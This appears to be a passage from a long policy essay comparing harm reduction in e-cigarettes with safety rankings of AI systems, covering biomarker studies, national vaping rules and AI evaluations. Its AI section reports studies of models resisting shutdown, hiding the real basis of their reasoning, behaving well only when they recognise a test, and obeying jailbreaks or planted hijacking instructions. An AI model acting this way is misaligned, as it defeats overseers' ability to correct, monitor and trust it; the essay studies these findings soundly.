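Young people show a similar pattern. *Biomarkers of Toxicant Exposure among Youth*, a 2025 comparison from Canada, England and the United States, found that those who only vaped had much less exposure than smokers to NNK and three other toxic substances, including acrolein, an irritant in smoke. Their exposure to these four substances did not differ significantly from that of young people who used neither product, but their levels of toluene, a solvent, were higher.

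The advantage of e-cigarettes over cigarettes is less clear for nicotine exposure. *Nicotine Exposure From Smoking Tobacco and Vaping Among Adolescents* (2025) measured nicotine breakdown products in urine and found averages of 3.10 units in those who only vaped, 3.78 in those who only smoked and 0.19 in those who did neither. The difference between vapers and smokers was not statistically significant, so there is little reason to expect young vapers to be much less dependent than young smokers.

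None of these percentages is r, because a 90 per cent fall in one carcinogen doesn't imply a 90 per cent fall in disease. Other chemicals matter too, and the damage does not always rise in proportion to the dose. One estimate of total harm based on biomarkers put vaping at about a third as harmful as smoking. The researchers considered that a likely upper limit, because the chemicals they could measure in smokers are accompanied by many others that are absent from vapour. Cutting harm to a third would still be a large reduction for an individual smoker. But an r of a third could reverse a regulator's decision, since the policy in the worked example above stopped reducing harm once r passed 0.29.

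### People who use both

The gains largely disappear in people who vape but keep smoking as before. Among the young people in the three-country comparison, those who did both had no less exposure to the main toxic substances than those who only smoked. Their average nicotine reading was 6.07, the highest of any group, though not significantly higher than that of those who only vaped.

Dual use, meaning both smoking and vaping, is common. Duke University School of Medicine's *A Blind Spot in E-Cigarette Research* describes a 2026 review of 71 trials of e-cigarettes for quitting smoking, more than 80 per cent of which did not report how many participants did both. In the trials that measured dual use, an average of 42.6 per cent of participants were doing both four weeks after they began to vape.

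Suppose 100 smokers take up vaping. 57 switch completely and cut their toxic exposure by 90 per cent, while the other 43 keep smoking and their exposure doesn't change. Average exposure across the group then falls by only 51 per cent, even though vaping involves a tenth of the exposure of smoking.

A similar dilution appears in randomised trials, which compare everyone offered an e-cigarette with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they switched. *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, the November 2025 update of a review by the research network Cochrane, found five trials with usable results on NNAL, of which three favoured e-cigarettes and two showed no difference. The results were too inconsistent to combine. *Latest developments in the use of e-cigarettes by people with schizophrenia* (2026) describes a trial in which NNAL fell more in the e-cigarette group at four weeks, but the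 advantage had faded by week eight. About 80 per cent of the e-cigarette group were still smoking.

In a companion trial, participants who received e-cigarettes reported cutting their cigarettes by 59 per cent, compared with 6 per cent in the comparison group, but the carbon monoxide in their breath was not significantly lower at 13 or 26 weeks. They may have smoked each remaining cigarette more intensely, or smoked more cigarettes than they reported.

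Supporters of harm reduction answer that dual use is often a stage on the way to quitting. *Harm Reduction Implications* describes it as a point on a gradient of risk, because many dual users smoke fewer cigarettes and some later quit. Joseph McClernon, the senior author of the Duke review, also acknowledges that partial switching may lead to quitting. But Squires and colleagues found that the benefit depends on vaping mostly replacing smoking.

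### The first large study of cancer

In 2026 *Nature Medicine* published a study of more than 4.5 million former smokers in South Korea. Lung cancer was 56 per cent more frequent (margin of error 24 to 97 per cent) among those who used e-cigarettes after quitting than among those who used nothing, according to the abstract as reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer. This comparison shows only that quitting everything is safer than vaping, which few people on either side would dispute.

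The comparison with people who went on smoking bears directly on r. Gueta (2026), in *Former smokers who vape face higher lung cancer and death risks*, gives the figures:

| Compared with current smokers | Lung cancer | Death from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Former smokers who used nothing | 44% lower | 37% lower |
| Former smokers who used e-cigarettes | 12% lower | 23% lower |

If e-cigarettes removed almost all the risk of smoking, we would expect the two rows to be close. In *Switching from cigs to ecigs does not significantly reduce lung cancer risk*, Glantz (2026) takes the result as strong evidence against the case for switching, and stresses that it held in both recent and long-term quitters and in many additional analyses.

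But the two groups had probably quit at very different times. Cook, Cohen and Cummings (2026), in *An Eleven-Year Cessation Gap among Korean Former Smokers*, used a more detailed national health survey from the same period. Former smokers who used e-cigarettes or heated tobacco had quit a median of eight months earlier, and the others twelve years earlier. Lung cancer risk falls slowly after quitting, so someone who quit eight months ago still has nearly the risk of a smoker, whether or not they vape. The gap also appeared among the long-term quitters, which weakens Glantz's reply. Of the product users, 79 per cent reported using heated tobacco, which contains tobacco leaf and is not an e-cigarette in the usual sense.

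This first survey sample included only 43 product users, but later waves showed the same gap. The Korean study also followed people for little more than five years on average, a short time for a new exposure to cause lung cancer. The study gives former smokers a reason to stop vaping too, if they can do so without going back to cigarettes, but it does not provide a usable value of r.

### Low-tar cigarettes

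Measurements also seemed to show that "light" cigarettes were safer. From 1967 the US government had cigarettes tested on a machine that took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute. By this measure, the average tar in American cigarettes fell from about 37 milligrams in the mid-1950s to about 12 in the late 1990s. A matching fall in disease would have made smoking much less deadly, but that did not happen.

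Manufacturers achieved much of the reduction by punching tiny holes in the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke. The machine left the holes open, but smokers covered them with their lips or fingers, often without knowing they were there. Smokers also drew harder and took more puffs to keep up their nicotine. If half of each puff is air from the holes, a smoker who blocks them can get about twice the smoke the machine recorded.

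In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute reviewed the evidence in Monograph 13, *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar and Nicotine*. It found that smokers who switched to lower-yield brands by choice appeared to make up for the lost nicotine completely. Fifty years of changes in cigarette design had brought no clear benefit to public health, and lung cancer had kept rising among older smokers.

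Earlier studies, by contrast, had found less lung cancer among people who smoked low-tar brands. The monograph explained why these findings could be misleading. Many of the studies compared people who smoked the same number of cigarettes a day, which hides the harm if people smoke more when they switch to weaker cigarettes. People who chose low-tar brands also differed from other smokers, often in ways that made them healthier regardless of brand.

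Many smokers switched to light (low-tar) cigarettes because they were worried about their health and thought these cigarettes were safer or a step towards quitting. But low-tar cigarettes were almost as harmful as regular ones (r was close to 1), so smokers who put off quitting because of them suffered almost the full harm of smoking.

People who switch to e-cigarettes are less likely to inhale more to make up for lost nicotine than people who switch to low-tar cigarettes, because an e-cigarette can supply as much nicotine as an ordinary cigarette. The high nicotine readings in young vapers are a worrying sign of dependence, but they also help to explain why e-cigarettes can replace cigarettes.

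### What a claim of lower risk has to show

Claims of lower risk need to be based on measurements of people using the product as they normally do. Smoking machines measured cigarettes accurately but didn't account for how people smoked them. Biomarkers are better because they reflect how a person uses the device, including any harder puffing. But a study limited to people who switch completely shows how safe e-cigarettes can be. Regulators also need to know about people who try to switch and end up using both e-cigarettes and cigarettes.

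NNAL is informative about cancer but much less so about the heart or dependence, and the evidence on diseases other than cancer is still weak. *Associations of exclusive e-cigarette use and dual use* (2026) pooled results from ten studies and found that high blood pressure was more common in dual users. It found no significant increase in people who only vaped, but its margins of error were wide enough that it could have missed an important one. *Association between electronic cigarette use and prediabetes, diabetes, and insulin resistance* (2026) found the same pattern for diabetes. Most vapers in such studies used to smoke, which makes it hard to isolate the effects of vaping. Squires and colleagues searched for British research on the health of people who vape and have never smoked, and found only one study that met their criteria. The relevant comparison for these people is with using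 nothing, so knowing that vaping is "95% less harmful than smoking" is of very little use to them.

Finally, people with no stake in the answer should be able to reach it too. Findings from interested parties can still be true; Berridge and colleagues note that a council funded by the tobacco industry supplied the statistics for the Royal College of Physicians' 1962 report, which brought the dangers of smoking to worldwide attention. But the public could not check the safety of light cigarettes for itself, and the companies that sold them knew more than they disclosed. Squires and colleagues address the problem by excluding every study with links to the tobacco or vaping industry. The Cochrane review keeps such studies, labels them and recalculates its results without them. Leaving out the industry-funded trial did not change its conclusion about acrolein, for which two trials with 474 participants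 showed lower exposure in the e-cigarette groups.

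## Which AI systems can be called safer

Cigarettes and e-cigarettes both deliver nicotine through the lungs, so researchers can compare them substance by substance. The harms from AI systems are harder to compare. Someone may use a system to commit fraud or break into a computer network. A user may also trust a system's mistaken output. Or a system may be what researchers call misaligned, pursuing a goal its developer never intended and getting around attempts to correct it. A feature that reduces one of these dangers often doesn't reduce the others, and sometimes makes them worse.

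### Restricted access or open weights

Restricted access protects best against misuse, because the developer can still block accounts or withdraw the model. Open-weight models rely mainly on their own refusals, which are weak. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, seemed harder to trick into harmful behaviour than other Chinese open-weight models. But CAISI had only tried to trick it through prompts, and noted that people who run the model themselves can get round its safeguards anyway.

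Open weights have a safety advantage too, because anyone can examine them. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured, without the developers' help, how well 19 open-weight models predict text. Outsiders could not do the same for the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, and saw those figures only when the two companies chose to publish them in November and December 2026.

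Anyone can inspect an open-weight model, but copies can't be recalled once people have downloaded them. How much the lack of a recall matters depends on the flaw. If researchers find that a model gives wrong drug doses, the developer can publish a corrected version, and most hospitals will want it. But if they find that the model helps people write malware, those who want malware will keep the old version.

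Releasing a model only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, reduces misuse by outsiders but does little about the risk from the developer's own use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats catastrophic harm from misaligned models as more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use.

### Tools or agents

A tool answers a question and leaves a person to decide what to do, whereas an agent takes the action itself. If a tool suggests deleting the wrong files, someone has a chance to notice the mistake before the files are deleted.

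*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a very capable system trained to describe the world accurately and to have no goals of its own. This should remove any reason to deceive people or resist shutdown. One part of the system would generate theories that could explain the available data. The other would weigh those theories to answer questions, giving each answer as a probability that reflects how uncertain the theories are. A Scientist AI could also check agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action causes harm. Other software would block the action if that chance was too high.

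However, a short program can turn a system that only answers questions into an agent. The program queries the system for the step most likely to achieve a goal, carries out that step, feeds back the result and repeats. The proposal also has no test results to compare with those of existing agents, because it is only a design and a research plan.

Requiring a person to approve each step has a weakness, because someone who must approve several hundred actions a day will soon stop reading them. A regulator would learn more from what a system can access and how many steps it takes before a person checks them than from whether its developer calls it a tool.

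### Readable reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. If those steps reflect how the model reached its answer, a person or another program can read them and catch a bad plan before the model carries it out.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the steps can be trusted in this way. It compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. In the cases where the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, 39 per cent. Both models are now old. Using a hint can also take little reasoning, so the result may be a poor guide to long and difficult tasks, where a model has more need to write things down. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming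 harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that leading models are becoming harder to oversee.

Overseers can still learn more from a model with partly readable reasoning than from one with none. But readability can change from one version of a model to the next, unlike the absence of tobacco in an e-cigarette, so one version might qualify for easier terms and its successor might not. A model with more readable reasoning can also have fewer restrictions on access. DeepSeek let users read R1's full reasoning, but it also published the model's weights, so nobody can recall it. OpenAI kept the weights of its o3 model private and showed users only summaries of its reasoning.

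### Accepting correction and shutdown

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. This addresses a common worry that agents will bypass restrictions when under pressure to finish a job. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to base development on a revised version from 2027. The code shows only what Microsoft intends until someone tests the resulting models.

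Researchers can test whether AI models allow themselves to be shut down. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), by the non-profit Palisade Research, describes an experiment in which models worked through simple maths problems and learned partway through that the computer was about to shut down. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 still interfered in 7 runs out of 100, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. Without that instruction, Claude interfered in 3 runs and Gemini in 9. The models differed, but one sentence in the instructions changed the results, so a regulator would need many such tests before using them to rank AI systems.

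Training a model to accept correction reduces the danger from misalignment but does nothing about misuse. It might make misuse easier, because a criminal who downloads an open-weight model also wants it to do as it is told.

### Narrow or general systems

A narrow system does one kind of job, such as reading X-rays or predicting the shapes of proteins. It has fewer abilities that people could misuse, and its developer can test a larger share of what it does. A general model can turn out to have abilities that nobody thought to test.

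But narrowness makes a system safer only if its one job is harmless. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) showed that a drug-discovery system could also be made to propose toxic molecules, producing about 40,000 in less than six hours. The system had no way to detect the misuse, whereas a general model may recognise what a request is for and refuse it.

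These criteria already conflict in products on the market. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. Because GLM-5.2 has open weights, it poses a greater risk of misuse than a restricted model of the same ability. But the restricted models at the frontier are considerably more capable, so a misaligned one could do more damage. Which of these a regulator should call safer therefore depends on whether it is trying to reduce misuse or misalignment.

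### What comparisons of models have found

The largest published safety gaps between models come from a September 2025 comparison of Chinese and American systems by CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST. According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, it covered three DeepSeek models and four leading American ones on 19 standardised tests. When given a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in material they were working with, an attack known as hijacking.

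Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to measurement error. But one common jailbreak is an easy test, and a determined attacker will try many. The rater also had an interest in the result. NIST's announcement quoted the US commerce secretary as saying the report showed clearly that "American AI dominates". The results may still be right, and other laboratories can rerun the tests on DeepSeek's models because their weights are public.

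CAISI's later results are more mixed. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American reference models and would help develop software that exploits security flaws, but it resisted jailbreaks and hijacking better than its Chinese rivals.

Many of CAISI's other findings on Chinese models concern ability. In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models. An earlier CAISI evaluation found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the American leaders. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, the successor to K2, was significantly weaker at hacking tasks than the newest frontier models. For a regulator worried about crime, weaker hacking ability is a safety advantage, but only until the next version is released.

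Comparisons also depend on who tests which models. A writer in Just Security, who led AI diplomacy at the US State Department, says that Chinese developers neither evaluate their models rigorously nor publish much about them, and that American government testing of them has been "slow and sporadic". CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results were then held up inside the government. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get its own assessment from the UK institute. A regulator may therefore have no evidence against a model only because nobody has tested it.

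Some of the clearest recent differences are between American companies. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions and records what each does when it doesn't know the answer. It can admit this or it can guess. The firm's autumn 2026 results appear in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*:

| Model | Effort setting | Share of questions it could not answer correctly on which it guessed |
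|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | not stated | 4% |

The firm calls this share the hallucination rate. It leaves out the questions a model gets right, so a regulator needs to know the model's accuracy too. Suppose one model answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the other ten, giving five false answers. A second model answers only 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on 11 per cent of the other 60. Its hallucination rate is far lower, but it gives six or seven false answers. A doctor who checks every answer might prefer the first model, while a patient who checks nothing might prefer the second because it more often declines to answer when it doesn't know.

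Independent ratings of developers cover more than tests of models do, but they measure the product less directly. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that has called for a pause in advanced AI development, asks outside experts to grade companies for its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and five other companies, including Meta and DeepSeek, got grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on preparing for catastrophic loss of control. The grades depend partly on whether a company publishes its plans. Google got a lower grade than Anthropic and OpenAI, yet its models had low rates of guessing a year later, which suggests that rating a company is a poor substitute for testing its models.

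### How the tests can mislead

Some safety tests mostly measure general ability. Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave dozens of language models a capability score based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely scores on safety benchmarks followed it. Several did so closely, including those on a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore raise its safety score by making its next model larger, and present the result as progress on safety. Scores on other tests, such as some for social bias, had little to do with capability. More capable models scored as more dangerous on tests of knowledge useful for making weapons.

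A higher benchmark score is better evidence about a model's mistakes than about its misalignment. A model that knows more makes fewer factual errors, so a regulator worried about errors can rely on the score, but it is not evidence that the model will accept correction.

Testing a model for misalignment may change its behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well because it recognises the test would be like the light cigarette, whose filter holes stayed open only on the smoking machine. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) adds that it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's behaviour or only its scores on alignment benchmarks. Cotra also thinks there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human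 control.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, faced these limits when it reviewed Anthropic's report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the company was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and they put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

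Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight", since it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing.

The argument from limited capability is hard to check. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the main models in the risk report, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 did too well for the tasks to measure the limits of its abilities. METR still judged it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

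Greater access did not remove all disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research. If a developer and a well-informed reviewer can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, a regulator has little hope of ranking several developers' models by the same measure.

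### Where a ranking is defensible

A regulator can defend a safety ranking for harms that are common and that testers can reproduce. False statements meet this condition. So do compliance with plainly malicious requests and the hijacking of agents, provided the ranking applies to particular versions and to services whose users cannot remove the safeguards. If a health service is choosing a chatbot for patients, and one model guesses 4 per cent of the time and another 59 per cent, it has good reason to examine the second closely, once it has also compared their accuracy.

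When two models are about equally capable, a regulator concerned about deliberate misuse can defend preferring one with restricted access over one with open weights. A developer that keeps the weights can close accounts and withdraw the model, so the preference doesn't depend on a benchmark. It is justified only if the developer watches for misuse and nobody steals the weights. It becomes doubtful when the restricted model is much more capable, because anyone who gets past its safeguards can do more with it.

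Nobody can yet justify ranking the leading AI models by their risk of misalignment. A regulator would be guessing if it told the public that one company's best model was less likely than another's to escape control. But it can reasonably ask for design features that plausibly reduce the risk, such as readable reasoning, training to accept shutdown, and limits on what an agent may do without approval.

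Even a sound ranking does not give r, the fraction of harm that remains after a switch. Compliance rates of 94 per cent for DeepSeek and 8 per cent for the American models would imply an r of about 0.09 if harm were proportional to compliance, but it almost certainly isn't. Many malicious requests lead to no harm, people who meet a refusal may try again or go elsewhere, and a more capable model's rare lapses may do more damage than a weaker model's frequent ones.

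### Limiting capability by perplexity

If a model's limited ability is the best evidence that it is safe, developers might agree to limit ability itself. In November 2026 Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure for doing so. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of a text. To find its perplexity, a tester takes text the model has not seen and looks up the probability p that it gave to each piece that actually came next. Then:

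Loss = average of −ln(p)

Perplexity = e raised to the power of the loss

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct piece of text a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10, and raising that probability to one fifth would lower its perplexity to 5. Pachocki argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from training models to predict text, so progress in prediction is the key to progress overall.

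Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, set out the wider plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far superintelligent AI can surpass people in capability. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI did not say where that limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

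Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool. But loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't measure reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

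凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives capability scores for four OpenAI models that show how much this can matter. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, supplies the comparison of loss between GPT-4o and o3:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | roughly equal to o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |
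| o1 | nearly equal to GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | roughly equal to GPT-4o | 149 |

A cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily game the measure. It could adjust training to make a model's loss look worse without making the model any weaker, and so stay under the limit. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

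A cap might also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour, so a developer could comply fully and end up with a more dangerous model. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov's study gives a rough estimate of how much progress would continue under a cap. Among its 19 open-weight models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. The first rate is 52 per cent of the second, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 per cent. If leading closed models behaved in the same way, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, especially under an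 actual cap, when companies would put all their effort into whatever it left unrestricted.

Halving the speed of progress would still be a large effect for one number to have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports publishing the figures but notes that scores are hard to compare between companies because they use different training data and divide text into pieces differently. One METR employee Mowshowitz quotes prefers perplexity to limits on computing power, because much recent progress has come from using that power more efficiently. Kaplan would keep loss as a measure, alongside a model's overall capability after training, its ability to avoid monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

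Any such cap would be an absolute standard. Developers would know when to stop, but a regulator would still need some other reason to prefer one model over another when both are below the limit.

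## What regulators did about e-cigarettes, and what followed

Randomised trials can show whether a smoker who gets an e-cigarette is more likely to quit, but not what happens when a whole country sells e-cigarettes. The buyers then include people who are not trying to quit and teenagers who have never smoked, so regulators have to look at countries that chose different rules.

### Whether e-cigarettes help people quit

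The Cochrane review is also the main summary of the quitting trials. Its August 2026 update, *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*, covers 80 studies of 29,861 adults who smoked. It estimates that 8 to 10 of every 100 people who try to quit with a nicotine e-cigarette will stop smoking for at least six months. The figure is 6 for nicotine replacement such as patches or gum, 6 for e-cigarettes without nicotine, and 5 for counselling alone or no help.

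The reviewers are confident about the comparison between e-cigarettes and nicotine replacement, which draws on 11 studies and 4,114 people. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Vapes more effective than other smoking cessation methods, Cochrane review finds* (2026) reports about four more quitters per 100 with e-cigarettes. An earlier edition of the review, which pooled seven trials, found that people were 59 per cent more likely to quit with e-cigarettes than with nicotine replacement (margin of error 30 to 93 per cent). The reviewers are less sure how e-cigarettes compare with no help, because participants knew what they were getting, and people who know they will get nothing may not try as hard to quit.

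The best-known single trial is reported in *A Randomized Trial of E-Cigarettes versus Nicotine-Replacement Therapy* (2019), by Peter Hajek and colleagues. Hajek also co-led Public Health England's evidence review and co-wrote the Cochrane review. The researchers randomly assigned 886 smokers who had come to English stop-smoking services to either a refillable e-cigarette with a bottle of liquid or a choice of nicotine replacement products for up to three months. Both groups had weekly counselling for at least four weeks. After a year, 18.0 per cent of the e-cigarette group had quit smoking, compared with 9.9 per cent of the other group, as confirmed by breath tests for carbon monoxide. About one extra person quit for every 12 given an e-cigarette.

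Most of those quitters still used nicotine, however. In the e-cigarette group 80 per cent of them were still vaping after a year, while only 9 per cent of the quitters in the other group still used nicotine replacement. About 3.7 per cent of the e-cigarette group had therefore given up both smoking and vaping, and 14.4 per cent had exchanged one for the other. If long-term use of patches and gum is harmless, the two groups gain equally when:

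3.7 + 14.4(1 − r) = 9.9

This gives r = 0.57. E-cigarettes did more good than nicotine replacement in this trial unless vaping is more than 57 per cent as harmful as smoking. Estimates from biomarkers are well below that. The calculation leaves out people who vaped but kept smoking. Someone who wants to end nicotine use would still prefer nicotine replacement.

John Britton, an epidemiologist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to updated review looking at vaping for smoking cessation* (2026), concludes that stop-smoking services should promote vaping as an option. The pooled trials support this for smokers who seek help. But fewer than 10 of every 100 people who tried e-cigarettes in those trials quit smoking for six months, so a government is unlikely to get most smokers to switch just by making e-cigarettes available.

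### England

English shops can sell e-cigarettes to anyone aged 18 or over. Rules from 2016 cap the nicotine at 20 milligrams per millilitre and limit the size of tanks and bottles. Manufacturers have to notify the medicines regulator before selling a product, but don't have to prove that it will improve public health. The government allows easy sale on the grounds that vaping is much less harmful than smoking. In 2023 it went beyond permitting e-cigarettes and announced Swap to Stop, a scheme to offer free starter kits to up to a million smokers.

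Smoking in the United Kingdom has fallen by about half since e-cigarettes became popular. The Office for National Statistics estimated that 20.2 per cent of adults smoked in 2011 and 10.6 per cent in 2024. In a separate survey of Great Britain, it found that more adults vaped (10.0 per cent) than smoked cigarettes (9.1 per cent) for the first time in 2024.

Youth vaping also grew. Surveys by the charity Action on Smoking and Health found that the share of 11- to 17-year-olds in Great Britain who vaped rose from about 4 per cent in 2020 to about 7 per cent in 2022, and was about the same in 2025. The rise coincided with the arrival of cheap, brightly coloured disposable vapes in sweet flavours. Illegal vapes spread too, many with larger tanks than the law allows. By 2023, trading standards officers in England were seizing more than a million a year.

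The United Kingdom banned disposable vapes in June 2025 to reduce waste and make vaping less attractive to children. Manufacturers had already brought out rechargeable versions that look similar and cost little more. The Tobacco and Vapes Bill, which the government introduced in November 2024, gives ministers powers over flavours, packaging and shop displays, and makes it illegal ever to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. The government still wants adult smokers to switch to vaping, so the new powers are an attempt to reduce the number of new users while keeping the benefit to those smokers.

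### New Zealand

In 2011 New Zealand's government adopted the goal of making the country smoke-free by 2025, which officials later took to mean that fewer than 5 per cent of adults would smoke daily. Under a 2020 law, general shops could sell vapes to adults only in tobacco, mint and menthol flavours, while specialist shops could sell the full range. The government wanted to make it easy for smokers to switch while reducing young people's exposure to vapes.

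The New Zealand Health Survey found that daily smoking fell from 16.4 per cent of adults in 2011/12 to 6.8 per cent in 2022/23. Much of the fall came in the last few years of that period, as daily vaping rose quickly, which is what one would expect if vaping displaced smoking. By 2024/25 daily vaping had risen another two percentage points, to 11.7 per cent, but daily smoking was still 6.8 per cent. Either the smokers most willing to switch had already done so, or many of the newer vapers would not otherwise have smoked. The country missed its target, and about 15 per cent of Māori adults still smoked every day.

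A school survey by New Zealand's branch of Action on Smoking and Health found that daily vaping among 14- and 15-year-olds rose from about 3 per cent in 2019 to 10 per cent in 2022, then fell to 8.7 per cent in 2024. Only about 1 per cent smoked daily. New Zealand also banned disposable vapes in June 2025. Adults can buy vapes legally in most towns, so there is less demand for illegal vapes than in Australia, and the authorities' main problem has been shops that sell to children.

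### Australia

Australia treats nicotine vapes as a medicine. From October 2021, an adult needed a doctor's prescription to buy one. The government reasoned that if vapes help people quit smoking, they belong in the health system, and that children should not find them in shops. But shops could still sell vapes without nicotine, which left a large gap in the rule. Many sold nicotine vapes with labels that didn't mention the nicotine.

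The National Drug Strategy Household Survey shows that the prescription rule did little to restrain vaping. Between 2019 and 2022–23, the share of Australians aged 14 and over who vaped rose from 2.5 to 7.0 per cent. Among those aged 14 to 17 it rose from 1.8 to 9.7 per cent. Daily smoking fell from 11.0 to 8.3 per cent over the same period.

The government then closed the gap by banning imports of disposable vapes in January 2024 and, from July, making it illegal for anyone except a pharmacy to sell any vape. Since October 2024, federal law has let adults buy lower-strength vapes from a pharmacist without a prescription. Generation Vape, a study by Cancer Council NSW and the University of Sydney, found that vaping among 14- to 17-year-olds fell from 17.5 per cent at the start of 2023 to 14.6 per cent in April 2025. The study measures vaping differently from the household survey, so only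 its trend is useful here. The fall may have begun before the new law took effect.

Few Australian vapers buy from pharmacies. The country's Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner estimates that illegal products make up nearly all vape sales and half or more of tobacco sales. Police link well over a hundred arson attacks on shops since 2023 to gangs fighting over the illegal trade.

The pharmacy rule probably explains much of Australia's illegal trade in vapes, but its opponents often go too far by blaming it for the whole illegal market. Any adult can legally buy cigarettes in Australia, so the illegal cigarette trade must have another cause, most obviously taxes that have pushed the price of a packet to around 40 Australian dollars. The two trades also affect each other, because a smoker who can get cheap illegal cigarettes has less reason to switch to vapes.

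### The American public-health test

In the United States, a company must get permission from the FDA before it sells a new tobacco product, a category that includes e-cigarettes. Under a 2009 law, the FDA must refuse unless the company shows that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The Fifth Circuit appeals court explained in *NicQuid, L.L.C. versus Food & Drug Administration* (2026) that the agency must weigh the risks and benefits for the whole population, and consider both how likely existing users are to stop using tobacco products and how likely non-users are to start.

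This is close to the earlier formula for net change in harm, though in 2014 the FDA also listed widespread dual use among the factors that could make the overall effect harmful. A product can therefore fail even if it is much safer than a cigarette, and can pass even if some teenagers will use it.

The law puts the burden of proof on the company. If nobody knows whether a new e-cigarette would help or harm the population, the FDA has to keep it off the market, while smokers can still buy cigarettes that were on sale before the law.

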